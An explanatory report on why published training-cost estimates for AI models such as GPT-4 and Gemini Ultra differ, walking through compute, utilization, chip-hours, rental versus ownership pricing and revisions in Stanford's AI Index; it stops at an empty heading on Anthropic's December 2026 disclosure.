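# Why published training cost estimates for the same AI model differ

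## How a training cost estimate is built

The training cost of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the price of the computing work that produces it. A model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini Ultra consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. In training, a cluster of specialised chips repeatedly runs text, images or other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Training a large model takes months. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 90 days and Gemini Ultra about 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

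Developers usually train smaller, experimental or failed versions of a model before the one they release. The best-known cost estimates cover only the final training run, which produced the released model.

Published cost estimates for the same model can differ widely. Those for GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million, and those for Gemini Ultra include $30 million and $191 million. Both ends of the GPT-4 range come from one paper, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), and they measure different things. The $40 million figure covers the value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity, while the $800 million figure is the price of buying the hardware outright. Other gaps have less simple causes, and finding them requires some knowledge of how an estimate is built.

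### Why outsiders estimate, and who they are

AI companies seldom reveal what they spend on training, as Stanford HAI noted in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Outsiders need at least some of these figures, or substitutes for them, to estimate a training cost.

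Secrecy also lets wrong estimates stand for a long time. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing resources behind the company's Claude models. McCandlish said most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Because the statement gives only an upper limit for most models and no dollar amount, outsiders can learn from it that they guessed high, but not by how much for any one model.

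Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute that dates from 2021, does much of the systematic estimating and keeps public databases of AI models and hardware. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes a yearly report called the AI Index. The 2024 and 2025 editions printed cost estimates that Epoch AI's researchers had prepared, so a figure credited to Stanford and one credited to Epoch may well be the same estimate. The research chapter of the 2026 edition has no section on training costs in dollars.

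SemiAnalysis, a newsletter and research firm that follows the chip industry, publishes its own analyses, partly behind a paywall, including Patel and Wong's (2023) *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. The general and trade press mostly repeats other people's numbers. Fortune (2024) reported the AI Index estimates for business readers, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* relayed a leaked figure of around $63 million for GPT-4.

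Developers occasionally give their own figures, usually in round numbers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train but did not itemise the total. Developers have inside knowledge of their costs, but readers can't properly compare a developer's figure with an outside estimate without a list of what the figure includes.

### From arithmetic to dollars

The simplest estimates rest on one multiplication, which Cottier and colleagues write as follows:

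**cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour**

A chip-hour is one accelerator chip in use for one hour. Accelerators are processors that do many calculations in parallel. Most AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia. Google has its own design, the tensor processing unit (TPU), which it uses itself and rents to customers over the internet. Cottier and colleagues note that as of 2024 Google had never sold a TPU, so anyone estimating the cost of a Google model had no purchase price to look up.

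Few developers publish their chip-hours, so estimators often have to derive them from the amount of arithmetic in the training run. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The total FLOP in a training run is its training compute. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easy to confuse with a total. For example, the 2025 AI Index uses "petaFLOP" for a total in a passage whose footnote defines it as a quadrillion operations per second.

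Where the developer has not reported the training compute, the estimator can often calculate it from the size of the model and of its training data. For language models of the usual kind, Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a rule of thumb:

**training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or word fragment. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If training passes over the same data more than once, the estimator multiplies by the number of passes. Some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI counts them as two, so a reader who misses the difference can be off by a factor of two.

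The next input is the chip's speed. Manufacturers publish a peak speed for each number format, since chips process short, less precise numbers faster than long ones. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition lists peak speeds of 312 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's A100 and 989 trillion for its successor, the H100, in the 16-bit formats common in AI training.

Chips in large training runs never reach their peak speed, because they wait for data from memory and for results from other chips in the cluster. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* defines utilization as the speed achieved divided by the theoretical maximum, and in large runs it is typically between 30% and 50%. Outsiders rarely know the value for a particular model. When Epoch AI broke the growth of training compute into its components, only 22 of the models in the analysis had a utilization estimate. For the rest, an estimator has to use a value from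 comparable models of the same period.

With these quantities in hand, the chain runs in three steps:

- chip-seconds = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization)
- chip-hours = chip-seconds ÷ 3,600
- cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

If the developer or a leak gives the number of chips and the length of the run, the estimator can multiply the two to get chip-hours, without needing the training compute or the utilization. For example, a cluster of 128 TPUs that runs for two days uses 256 chip-days, or 6,144 chip-hours. This is the better starting point when both numbers are reliable, because it requires one less guess, but one of them is often missing. Cottier and colleagues found that they could estimate chip-hours more often, and more reliably, than they could estimate training time and chip count separately.

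Estimators also use the same chain in reverse to find an unknown training compute. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on the V100, an older Nvidia GPU. Epoch AI multiplied those chip-days by 86,400 seconds, by the V100's peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and by an assumed utilization of 30% to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A training compute figure inferred from chip-hours is not independent evidence for those chip-hours, because it was calculated from them and from a guess about utilization.

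The last input is the price of using the chips. An estimator who uses rental prices looks up what a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers over the internet) charged per hour for the chip around the time of the training run. That rate already includes electricity and the network between the chips, as Cottier, Rahman and colleagues explain in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024). An estimator who assumes that the developer owns its chips must find the purchase price, work out how much of that value the run used up, and add the cost of electricity.

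### An example in round numbers

A hypothetical model has 60 billion parameters and is trained on a single pass through 10 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training compute is 6 × (60 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Suppose the chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to that of an H100, and utilization is 40%. Each chip then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Dividing the compute by that speed gives 9 billion chip-seconds, or 2.5 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $5 million.

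An estimator who instead knew that the developer had used 2,500 chips for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) could multiply the two to get the same 2.5 million chip-hours, and so the same $5 million.

Cost is proportional to compute if the other inputs stay the same. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 28 times as large as the example, would cost roughly $139 million with the same hypothetical inputs. Cost is inversely proportional to utilization, so the example would cost a third more at 30% utilization than at 40%, and a fifth less at 50%.

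### Where two careful estimators part

Two competent people can follow this chain without a slip and still publish very different totals. They can part at four places.

Two people estimating the training cost of the same model may assume different chip-hours because they disagree about the compute, the utilization, the number of chips or the length of the run. They may also price those hours differently, one using rental prices and the other the cost of owning the chips. Cottier and colleagues applied both methods to leading models and found that rental prices gave estimates about twice as high on average.

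Estimates may also differ because they use different hardware prices. Large buyers do not necessarily pay the list price, and TPUs had no list price. This matters most for estimates based on owning the hardware, but rental customers negotiate too. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers for quotes and found that actual prices can be substantially lower than public ones.

Finally, estimates may count different activities. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index states that its training compute figures cover only the final run, which leaves out earlier test runs. It also reports a cost of about $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, but adds that critics put the true development cost significantly higher once salaries, capital spending and research are included. These critics may accept the chip-hours counted in the $6 million figure but still reject it as the cost of developing the model.

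The estimate is calculated by multiplying its inputs, so differences at these four places multiply too. In the table, two estimators use defensible inputs for the invented model, one choosing inputs that lower the estimate and the other choosing inputs that raise it. The low estimator assumes that owning a chip costs $1 per hour of use at list price, then takes a quarter off for a bulk discount. The example leaves out electricity to keep the arithmetic simple.

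| Input | Low estimate | High estimate | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours of the final run | 2.0 million (50% utilization) | 3.33 million (30% utilization) | 1.67 |
| Cost basis | Ownership, $1.00 per chip-hour | Rental, $2.00 per chip-hour | 2.00 |
| Hardware price | Quarter off, so $0.75 per chip-hour | No discount | 1.33 |
| Activities counted | Final run only | Final run plus experiments of equal size | 2.00 |
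| **Total** | **$1.5 million** | **$13.3 million** | **8.9** |

The two estimates use the same model, data and chip, and none of their inputs differ by more than a factor of two. Both utilization values are within the typical range. Their totals still differ almost ninefold, so someone who saw only the totals might wrongly suspect a gross error in one of them.

Every choice in the table pushes the total in the same direction, which seldom happens in real estimates, where differences can just as easily offset one another. An estimator who assumes too many chip-hours and too low a price may reach the right total by luck, and two published figures can match even when their inputs differ. Cottier and colleagues dealt with this by giving each uncertain input a range, drawing values at random from all the ranges and multiplying them to see how widely the totals varied.

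## The published figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google released Gemini Ultra late that year. GPT-4 has six published figures for its training cost, and Gemini Ultra has two.

Cottier and colleagues supplied three of the eight published figures, and Stanford HAI supplied two in the 2024 AI Index. The $63 million figure for GPT-4 comes from Patel and Wong's article for SemiAnalysis. Sam Altman gave a minimum. Yafah Edelman has put the cost at about $500 million by attributing a wider range of spending to the model.

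| Model | Figure | Source | What it measures | Inputs behind it | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Value the hardware lost during the final run, plus energy | Chip-hours, hardware prices, depreciation rate, power use | None beside the figure |
| GPT-4 | $63 million | Patel and Wong, July 2023 | Computing for the final run | Details of the training cluster, for paying subscribers | Approximate figure |
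| GPT-4 | $78 million | Stanford HAI, April 2024 | Cloud rental price of the final run | Chip type, number and hours; archived cloud prices | None |
| GPT-4 | More than $100 million | Sam Altman, April 2023 | "Training", undefined | None given | Lower limit only |
| GPT-4 | About $500 million | Yafah Edelman | More than the chip time of the final run | An argument about which spending to count | Approximate figure |
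| GPT-4 | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Up-front price of the cluster | Number of servers, server price, networking | None beside the figure |
| Gemini Ultra | $30 million | Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Value the hardware lost during the final run, plus energy | As for GPT-4, but with an estimated production cost for Google's chips | None beside the figure |
| Gemini Ultra | $191 million | Stanford HAI, April 2024 | Cloud rental price of the final run | Chip type, number and hours; archived cloud prices | None |

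Three of the GPT-4 figures estimate the cost of chip time for the final training run, and they are within a factor of two of one another. The full list spans a factor of twenty because it also includes the price of buying the hardware. Hardware keeps most of its value after a run of a few months, and Cottier and colleagues found that buying a cluster costs ten to a hundred times as much as the value the cluster loses during one run.

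Gemini Ultra's rental estimate is 6.4 times its ownership estimate, compared with about two times for GPT-4. By the rental method, Gemini Ultra cost 2.4 times as much as GPT-4, but by the ownership method it cost a quarter less. Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPUs. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what these chips cost to produce, and they say their TPU-based results are generally more uncertain than the rest.

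The figures also differ in how exact they look. Stanford HAI's chart gives GPT-4's cost as $78,352,034. That figure is the unrounded result of a multiplication, since nobody outside OpenAI knows its chip-hours or prices that precisely. Cottier and colleagues rounded GPT-4's cost to $40 million. They gave a 90% interval for their estimate of how fast costs are growing, but none for the $40 million.

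### Where the estimates come from

The figures of $40 million in a research paper, $63 million in an industry newsletter and $78 million in a Stanford report are closely related. A reader could easily mistake them for the results of three separate investigations that roughly agree.

Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman of Epoch AI led the cost research for the 2024 AI Index and are the first two authors listed on the paper that contains the $40 million figure. Their four co-authors include Loredana Fattorini and Nestor Maslej, who work on the AI Index at Stanford, where Maslej manages it. The Index published the rental-price estimates first, in April 2024. The paper followed within about two months, repeating some of those estimates for comparison and adding the ownership method. A year later, the 2025 Index referred readers to the paper for details of the methodology.

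The two methods differ mainly in the price of a chip-hour, so the ratio of $78 million to $40 million shows how much the choice of price matters. An error in the number of chip-hours would affect both figures equally, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

OpenAI's publications do not describe the cluster that trained GPT-4, so the chip-hours cannot have come from them. In Epoch AI's summary of the research, Cottier and colleagues mention developer disclosures and "credible third-party reporting" as sources for the hardware and length of a training run. Much of what the public knows about GPT-4's cluster comes from one such report, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel and Wong from July 2023. They wrote that they had gathered their information from many sources, but they named none of them in the free part of the article.

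So the $63 million and $78 million estimates may well rely on much the same description of the cluster. If they do, the 24% gap between them comes mostly from different assumptions about the hourly price of a chip.

If this account overstated the number of chips by half, every figure based on that number would also be too high by half. The corrected values would be about $27 million instead of $40 million, $42 million instead of $63 million, and $52 million instead of $78 million, and the price of buying the cluster would drop from $800 million to about $533 million. The corrected figures would agree with one another exactly as well as the originals do, so their agreement is very little evidence that the chip count is right.

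For Gemini Ultra there is even less to compare, since both figures come from the same group of researchers.

### What Altman said about GPT-4

Altman's figure is the only one from inside OpenAI, and it predates the SemiAnalysis article by three months. Altman was speaking at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 13 April 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023), published the next day.

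Kundu gives the fullest account of the exchange in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, on the technology site TechSpot. Someone at the event asked Altman about speculation that training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, and he said it had cost more than that but did not elaborate. On this account, the $100 million figure came from the speculation and is not a rounded total from OpenAI's books. Altman confirmed only that it was too low.

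Altman's statement sets only a lower limit, so it is compatible with a cost of $101 million or $800 million. Whether it contradicts the lower estimates depends on what he was counting, which the reported answer doesn't make clear. If he meant the computing for the final run, then all three estimates of that cost are too low, the $78 million estimate by more than a fifth and the $40 million estimate by more than half. If he also included experiments, failed runs and salaries, there may be no contradiction. He may also have meant what OpenAI paid for computing under its own contracts, which could differ from both a public rental price and an estimate of depreciation.

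Stanford HAI's 2024 edition printed Altman's figure of "over $100 million" on the same page as its own estimate of $78 million, without commenting on the difference. The 2025 edition also cites Altman's statement and gives its own estimate as $79 million.

Some writers have kept the "more than" and others have dropped it. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) puts the words in quotation marks and calls the statement vague. But Fortune (2023), reporting on the same MIT event five days after it took place, wrote that GPT-4's training "reportedly cost $100 million". Without the qualifier, the figure looks like one more estimate, not far from $78 million, that supports the others, when "more than $100 million" is a reason to suspect that the other estimates are too low or leave something out.

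### How the AI Index revised its own figures

Estimates from a single publisher can also change from year to year. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) contains the first in this series of estimates, which the AI Index's own team calculated before it began working with Epoch AI on costs. The 2023 chart covers models released from 2019 to 2022, so it omits GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. It includes GPT-4's predecessor, OpenAI's GPT-3, as well as Google's PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia built together. In 2024, the AI Index added the Transformer, a small Google model from 2017 that introduced the design behind nearly all later language models.

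| Model | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | $930 | $670 |
| GPT-3 | $1.80 million | $4.32 million | $4 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | $11.35 million | $6.41 million | $6 million |
| PaLM | $8.01 million | $12.39 million | $12 million |
| GPT-4 | – | $78.35 million | $79 million |
| Gemini Ultra | – | $191.40 million | $192 million |

Between 2023 and 2024, the estimate for GPT-3 rose by a factor of 2.4 and the one for PaLM rose by 55%, while the one for Megatron-Turing NLG fell by 44%. The 2024 edition's adjustment for inflation can't have caused these changes, because it would have moved all three estimates in the same direction and by far smaller amounts.

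The method had changed. In 2023 Stanford HAI used the developer's figure for training time where possible and otherwise calculated it from the training compute, assuming 40% utilization if the developer had not reported a value. It then multiplied this time by the closest hourly price it could find for the developer's hardware. If it had prices from before and after the training run, it estimated a value between them, assuming that prices fall exponentially.

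Epoch AI's researchers were stricter about prices. For the 2024 edition, as Stanford HAI explains in an appendix, they searched archived price lists from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and used the rate for customers who commit to three-year rentals. To approximate the price at the time of training, they counted back from a model's publication date by the length of the training run plus two months. If they found no suitable price, they used the nearest substitute, such as the same chip from another provider. They could estimate a cost for only 48 of the 138 models that met their criteria, because they lacked the necessary information for the rest.

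The charts in both editions show only totals, so a reader can't tell how much of the change for GPT-3 came from different chip-hours and how much from a different hourly price. Outside evidence weakly favours the higher figure. According to Meyer, the cloud provider Lambda had suggested a cost of over $4.6 million for GPT-3. That is close to the 2024 estimate and about two and a half times the 2023 one.

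PaLM's revision is odder because it raised an estimate that was already thought to be probably too high. In 2023 Stanford HAI labelled each estimate high, middle or low relative to the likely true cost. It labelled PaLM's $8.01 million high because the team had used the prices Google charges cloud customers for its TPUs, and thought that Google's internal cost was probably lower. A year later the estimate was still based on cloud prices but had risen by half. The chart no longer included the labels, and the appendix instead had a general warning that some developers had bought their hardware, so their true costs might vary.

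The reasoning behind PaLM's label also applies to Gemini Ultra, another Google model for which the estimators used cloud prices. By the 2023 edition's standards, the $191 million estimate would probably have been labeled "high".

Revised cost estimates for old models also affect claims about growth. The 2024 estimate for Gemini Ultra is 44 times the 2024 estimate for GPT-3, but 106 times the 2023 estimate. Taking the GPT-3 figure from one edition and the Gemini Ultra figure from the next would more than double the apparent increase.

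The estimates mostly changed little between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Those for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra each rose by less than 1%, and the 2025 edition dropped the decimals from the dollar amounts for GPT-3, PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG. Both editions used cloud rental prices, chose them by nearly identical rules, and adjusted for inflation. An update to more recent dollars might explain the two small rises, but not the 28% drop in the Transformer's estimate. Stanford HAI states that it worked with Epoch AI to "update and refine" the estimates, but does not explain individual changes. The 2025 edition also selected models more narrowly. In 2024 a model had to be above the median in training compute for its period, while in 2025 it had to be among the ten largest at its release, with the Transformer added separately for context.

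The 2025 edition also describes the 2024 estimates as the Index's first, although the 2023 edition had printed costs for more than 20 models. A reader who relied on that description would not know that the GPT-3 estimate had more than doubled since the 2023 edition.

The series appears to stop there. Stanford HAI's 2026 research chapter has no section on training costs, though it still covers training compute and includes an estimate of the carbon emissions from training xAI's Grok 4.

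### How a figure loses its definition

The report that introduced the $78 million figure defines it fully only in the appendix to the 2024 edition, as the price of renting the hardware-hours at a three-year rate, which may differ from what the developer paid. The body of the chapter describes the estimate as "based on cloud compute rental prices". In the list of highlights at the front, Stanford HAI shortened this to "$78 million worth of compute". A Stanford HAI news post about the report simplified it again, saying new estimates suggested that GPT-4 "cost $78 million to train".

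Journalists tend to work from highlights. Lazzaro (2024), in *U.S. tech companies dominate the generative AI boom*, an article in Fortune's AI newsletter, repeated the "worth of compute" wording, which gave the figure accurately but didn't say it was based on rental prices. Lazzaro added that $78 million was slightly lower than some previous estimates, which is true of Altman's statement, for instance. But without the definitions, a reader would assume that the earlier figures measured the same thing and that the new one had corrected them.

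The following year, Tom's Hardware (2025) reported the Index's estimates as actual spending. Citing the 2025 edition, it said that OpenAI, Meta and Google had on average "spent 28 times as much money" on their latest flagship models as on the previous ones. The Index had estimated what the computing would have cost at cloud prices, and had warned that companies with their own hardware may have paid a different amount.

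The multiple of 28 is also less reliable than it appears. It matches the average of three ratios from the Index's rounded figures: about 20 for OpenAI (GPT-3 to GPT-4), 7 for Google (PaLM 2 to Gemini Ultra) and 57 for Meta (Llama 2-70B to Llama 3.1-405B). Meta's ratio dominates the average, and it uses a figure of $3 million for Llama 2-70B. The 2024 edition gave $3.93 million, so either the estimate fell or someone dropped the decimals. With the older figure, Meta's ratio falls to 43 and the average to about 23.

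The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *AI Model Training Cost Have Skyrocketed by More than 4,300% Since 2020*, which passes on data from the website AltIndex, contains a different kind of error. It puts the cost of training Gemini between $30 million and $191 million and that of GPT-4 between $41 million and $78 million. Each pair combines an ownership estimate with a rental estimate, which measure different things, but presents them like the ends of an uncertainty range. A value halfway between them, such as $110 million for Gemini Ultra, is not an estimate of either cost.

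The same article attributes the remaining gap for GPT-4 to staff, stating that the cost rose to over $100 million once they were included. Altman's reported answer does not mention staff. The article's staff share, 29% to 49% of the total, comes from Cottier and colleagues, who calculated it for a model's whole development using the ownership method. Adding staff in that proportion to $41 million gives only $58 million to $80 million. The total passes $100 million only if the calculation starts from the $78 million rental estimate, to which those percentages do not apply.

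## How many chip-hours the run took: compute, utilization and duration

The $40 million, $63 million and $78 million estimates for GPT-4 all put a price on the chip-hours of the final training run. An estimator can calculate chip-hours from the training compute (the compute route) or from the number of chips and the length of the run (the duration route). Outsiders often lack the inputs for either route, but for GPT-4 they have a leaked set of inputs for both.

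### GPT-4 by both routes

Patel and Wong reported that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on roughly 25,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days, at 32% to 36% utilization. Dividing the compute by the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, adjusted for utilization, gives 60 million chip-hours at 32% and 53 million at 36%. Running 25,000 chips for 95 days takes 57 million chip-hours.

| Route | Assumption | Chip-hours |
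|---|---|---|
| Compute | 25% utilization | 77 million |
| Compute | 32% utilization | 60 million |
| Compute | 36% utilization | 53 million |
| Compute | 50% utilization | 38 million |
| Duration | 90 days | 54 million |
| Duration | 95 days | 57 million |
| Duration | 100 days | 60 million |

With the leaked inputs, the two routes agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the inputs may not be independent. One equation links compute, number of chips, duration and utilization, so any three determine the fourth. Performing 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 25,000 A100s requires 35% utilization over 90 days or 32% over 100 days, which is almost exactly the reported range. Someone therefore probably calculated one of the four figures from the other three.

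The check rules out some large errors. If OpenAI had used only 12,500 A100s for the same compute and duration, the chips would have needed a utilization of 64% to 71%, well above the usual 30% to 50%. With 50,000 chips, utilization would have been 16% to 18%, which is implausibly low for a company with OpenAI's experience. But if the compute and the chip count were both too high by the same proportion, the figures would still be consistent.

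The compute estimate also depends on which parameters are counted. According to Patel and Wong, GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. Such a model is called sparse, and it is usually a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through a few of many parallel blocks. The rule of six operations per parameter per token applies only to the parameters in use. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, counting all of them makes the compute estimate eight times too high.

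In the table, raising the assumed utilization from 25% to 50% while keeping the compute figure fixed halves the chip-hours from 77 million to 38 million. At the hourly price implied by the $78 million estimate and 57 million chip-hours, the run would cost about $105 million at 25% utilization and $53 million at 50%. Only the higher cost is above the $100 million minimum that Sam Altman gave, so a guess about utilization can determine whether an estimate appears to contradict him.

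Duration is no easier to guess. To estimate when a run of unknown length had started, Cottier and colleagues assumed it had lasted about 33 days, the median in their data. GPT-4's run reportedly lasted nearly three times as long. Multiplying 25,000 chips by the median duration would give only about 20 million chip-hours.

### The chip-hours behind the published GPT-4 figures

Cottier and colleagues priced an A100 at $15,000 in 2020, or about $30,600 with their allowances for the server and network. At that price, $800 million buys about 26,000 chips. This is close to the 25,000 that Patel and Wong reported, which suggests that both estimates refer to the same cluster.

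The $40 million estimate fits the same description. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a 95-day run would have begun in May, when the hardware was nearly two years old. At the paper's depreciation rate, each chip was then losing about $0.64 of value per hour. Over 57 million chip-hours, that is $36 million, and electricity, which averages 9% of these estimates, brings the total to $40 million. Cottier and colleagues therefore almost certainly used the leaked cluster or something very close to it.

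Cottier and colleagues consider the chip-hours behind their estimates accurate to within a factor of three. For GPT-4, that means between 19 million and 171 million chip-hours. At the reported compute, A100s would need 19 million chip-hours even if they ran constantly at peak speed, so uncertain utilization can't explain the whole range. The true number could be near the bottom of the range only if the compute figure were also too high.

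### Why utilization varies

Utilization depends on the software, the size and design of the cluster, the model, and how often the hardware fails. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) measured several of these effects for SemiAnalysis using Nvidia's benchmark programs on Nvidia's own H100 cluster.

In one test, GPT-3 was trained on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. In a 16-bit number format, utilization rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December. The chips and the model stayed the same, while Nvidia's engineers improved the code for arithmetic and for communication between chips. Work that took 100 chip-hours in January would have taken 63 in December. An estimator therefore needs to know when a run took place and on which chips.

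Chips in larger clusters have to communicate more, which can lower utilization. Patel and Nishball measured about 54% utilization for Llama 3 405B on clusters of 576 to 2,304 H100s. Meta achieved 41% when it trained the model on 16,000 H100s, dividing the work among the chips in a similar way. Cluster size may not explain the whole difference, since Meta's run came before some of the software improvements of 2024. In a later phase of Meta's run, which used much longer passages of text, utilization fell to 38% because the chips had to exchange more data.

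Benchmarks at smaller scale showed little sign of such a drop in utilization. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, going from 64 chips to 2,048 lowered 16-bit utilization only from 54.5% to 53.7%. Patel and Nishball used the benchmark result for the 405-billion-parameter model to estimate that pretraining it would cost $29.1 million. At the 41% utilization that Meta achieved and the same hourly cost, the estimate would be about $38 million.

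Utilization also varies between cloud providers. Patel and Nishball found that an older H100 service from Google Cloud had utilization 10% below the average for a model about the size of Llama 70B, and 15% to 20% below for a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that customers should pay correspondingly less per hour, so a low price per chip-hour may partly reflect lower utilization. Estimators who combine that price with an average utilization would underestimate the cost.

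Hardware failures matter more as clusters grow. Cottier and colleagues cite one or two failures a week on the 384 A100s that trained BLOOM, an open language model. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 25,000 A100s would have 65 to 130 a week, or roughly 9 to 19 a day. The chips usually work in step, so one failed chip can stop the entire job until engineers or software restart it from the last saved copy. The cluster loses the time spent restarting and the work done since that copy.

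New hardware can be less reliable. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that no developer had yet completed a large training run on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system that links 72 chips in one rack. Its software was immature and the copper connections between its chips were unreliable, so Patel and Nishball included downtime and lost engineering time in their cost comparison.

Because of these stoppages, utilization figures for the same run can differ. Suppose the chips reach 40% of peak speed while working, but the job is stopped for a tenth of the time. A short benchmark would give a utilization of 40%, while a calculation from total compute, chip count and calendar days would give 36%. An estimator who applies a benchmark figure to a run of several months has to add the time lost to stoppages separately.

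The number format also affects the estimate. On Llama 3 405B, Patel and Nishball measured about 43% utilization in an 8-bit format and 54% in a 16-bit one. But the H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers, so the 8-bit run was about 1.6 times as fast. Applying the 43% to the 16-bit peak would double the estimated chip-hours. Developers seldom disclose the format they used, so outsiders have to guess both the format and the utilization.

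### Gemini Ultra, without a leak

Google said it trained Gemini Ultra on TPU v4 chips but did not disclose the training compute or the number of chips. Estimators therefore have to infer the compute from other evidence, such as the model's scores on standard tests, or guess how many chips Google could have assigned to the run.

The $30 million estimate suggests that Cottier and colleagues assumed about 135 million chip-hours. They put Google's cost for a TPU v4 at $5,176, or about $10,400 with the server and network. TPU v4s date from 2021, so they had lost about two years' value by the time of the run, and each was losing roughly another $0.20 per hour. Subtracting 9% of the $30 million for electricity and dividing the rest by that hourly loss gives the number of chip-hours.

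Using 135 million chip-hours in 100 days would take about 56,000 TPUs. Cottier and colleagues rate a TPU v4 at 28% of an H100's speed, or about 277 trillion FLOP/s. At 30% to 50% utilization, the run would total between 4 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two to three times the reported compute for GPT-4.

These numbers are the estimators' assumptions, not evidence of what Google did. Gemini Ultra's assumed chip-hours are about 2.4 times GPT-4's, and its rental estimate is also 2.4 times as high, so the rental estimates differ mainly because of the chip-hours. Nobody outside Google has been able to check the chip-hours for Gemini Ultra.

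Cottier and colleagues give a single factor of three for the uncertainty in chip-hours, with no wider range for models whose developers withheld the details. For Gemini Ultra, that factor gives a range of 45 million to 405 million chip-hours, equivalent to running between 19,000 and 169,000 TPUs for 100 days. They assign wider ranges to the total cost of models trained on TPUs, but that is because they are unsure what the chips cost. A factor of three seems cautious for GPT-4, whose reported cluster is consistent with its reported compute, but may be too narrow for Gemini Ultra.

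### Reinforcement learning as a second unknown

For GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, estimators could reasonably treat training as one run over a fixed body of data. That stage is now called pretraining, and much of a model's ability may come from the stage after it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this second stage as reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Typically, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

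Ability can improve a lot even when pretraining hardly changes. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and by their scores on an Anthropic index that combines many tests. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o1 scored 142.5. A later model, o3, scored 149 with only slightly lower loss.

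Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. An outsider estimating compute from the size of the pretrained model and its data could assign nearly the same cost to models that had received very different amounts of later training. The scores can't be used to work out how much more compute the stronger models took, because better training tasks may also have raised them.

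The usual rule for compute also needs adjusting for reinforcement learning, because the model writes much of its own training data. Producing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. Developers may also discard many of the model's attempts, which adds to the compute spent producing tokens but not to the compute spent learning from them. None of this can be estimated from the number of tokens in the original dataset.

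Even if outsiders knew the compute, they would need another utilization figure to convert it into chip-hours. A model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chips read the model's parameters from memory. Patel and Wong calculated that eight H100s running a trillion-parameter model, with all its parameters in use, for a single user at 20 tokens per second would operate at under 5% of their peak speed. Developers can raise utilization by generating many answers at once, but outsiders don't know by how much.

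Suppose, for example, that a developer pretrains a model with GPT-4's reported compute on A100s at 35% utilization, which takes 55 million chip-hours. The developer then uses a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning at an average utilization of 10%, which takes another 38 million chip-hours. This second stage accounts for a sixth of the total compute but 41% of the chip-hours. An estimator who left it out would report 55 million chip-hours instead of 93 million. One who included its compute but assumed 35% utilization throughout would report 66 million.

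### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

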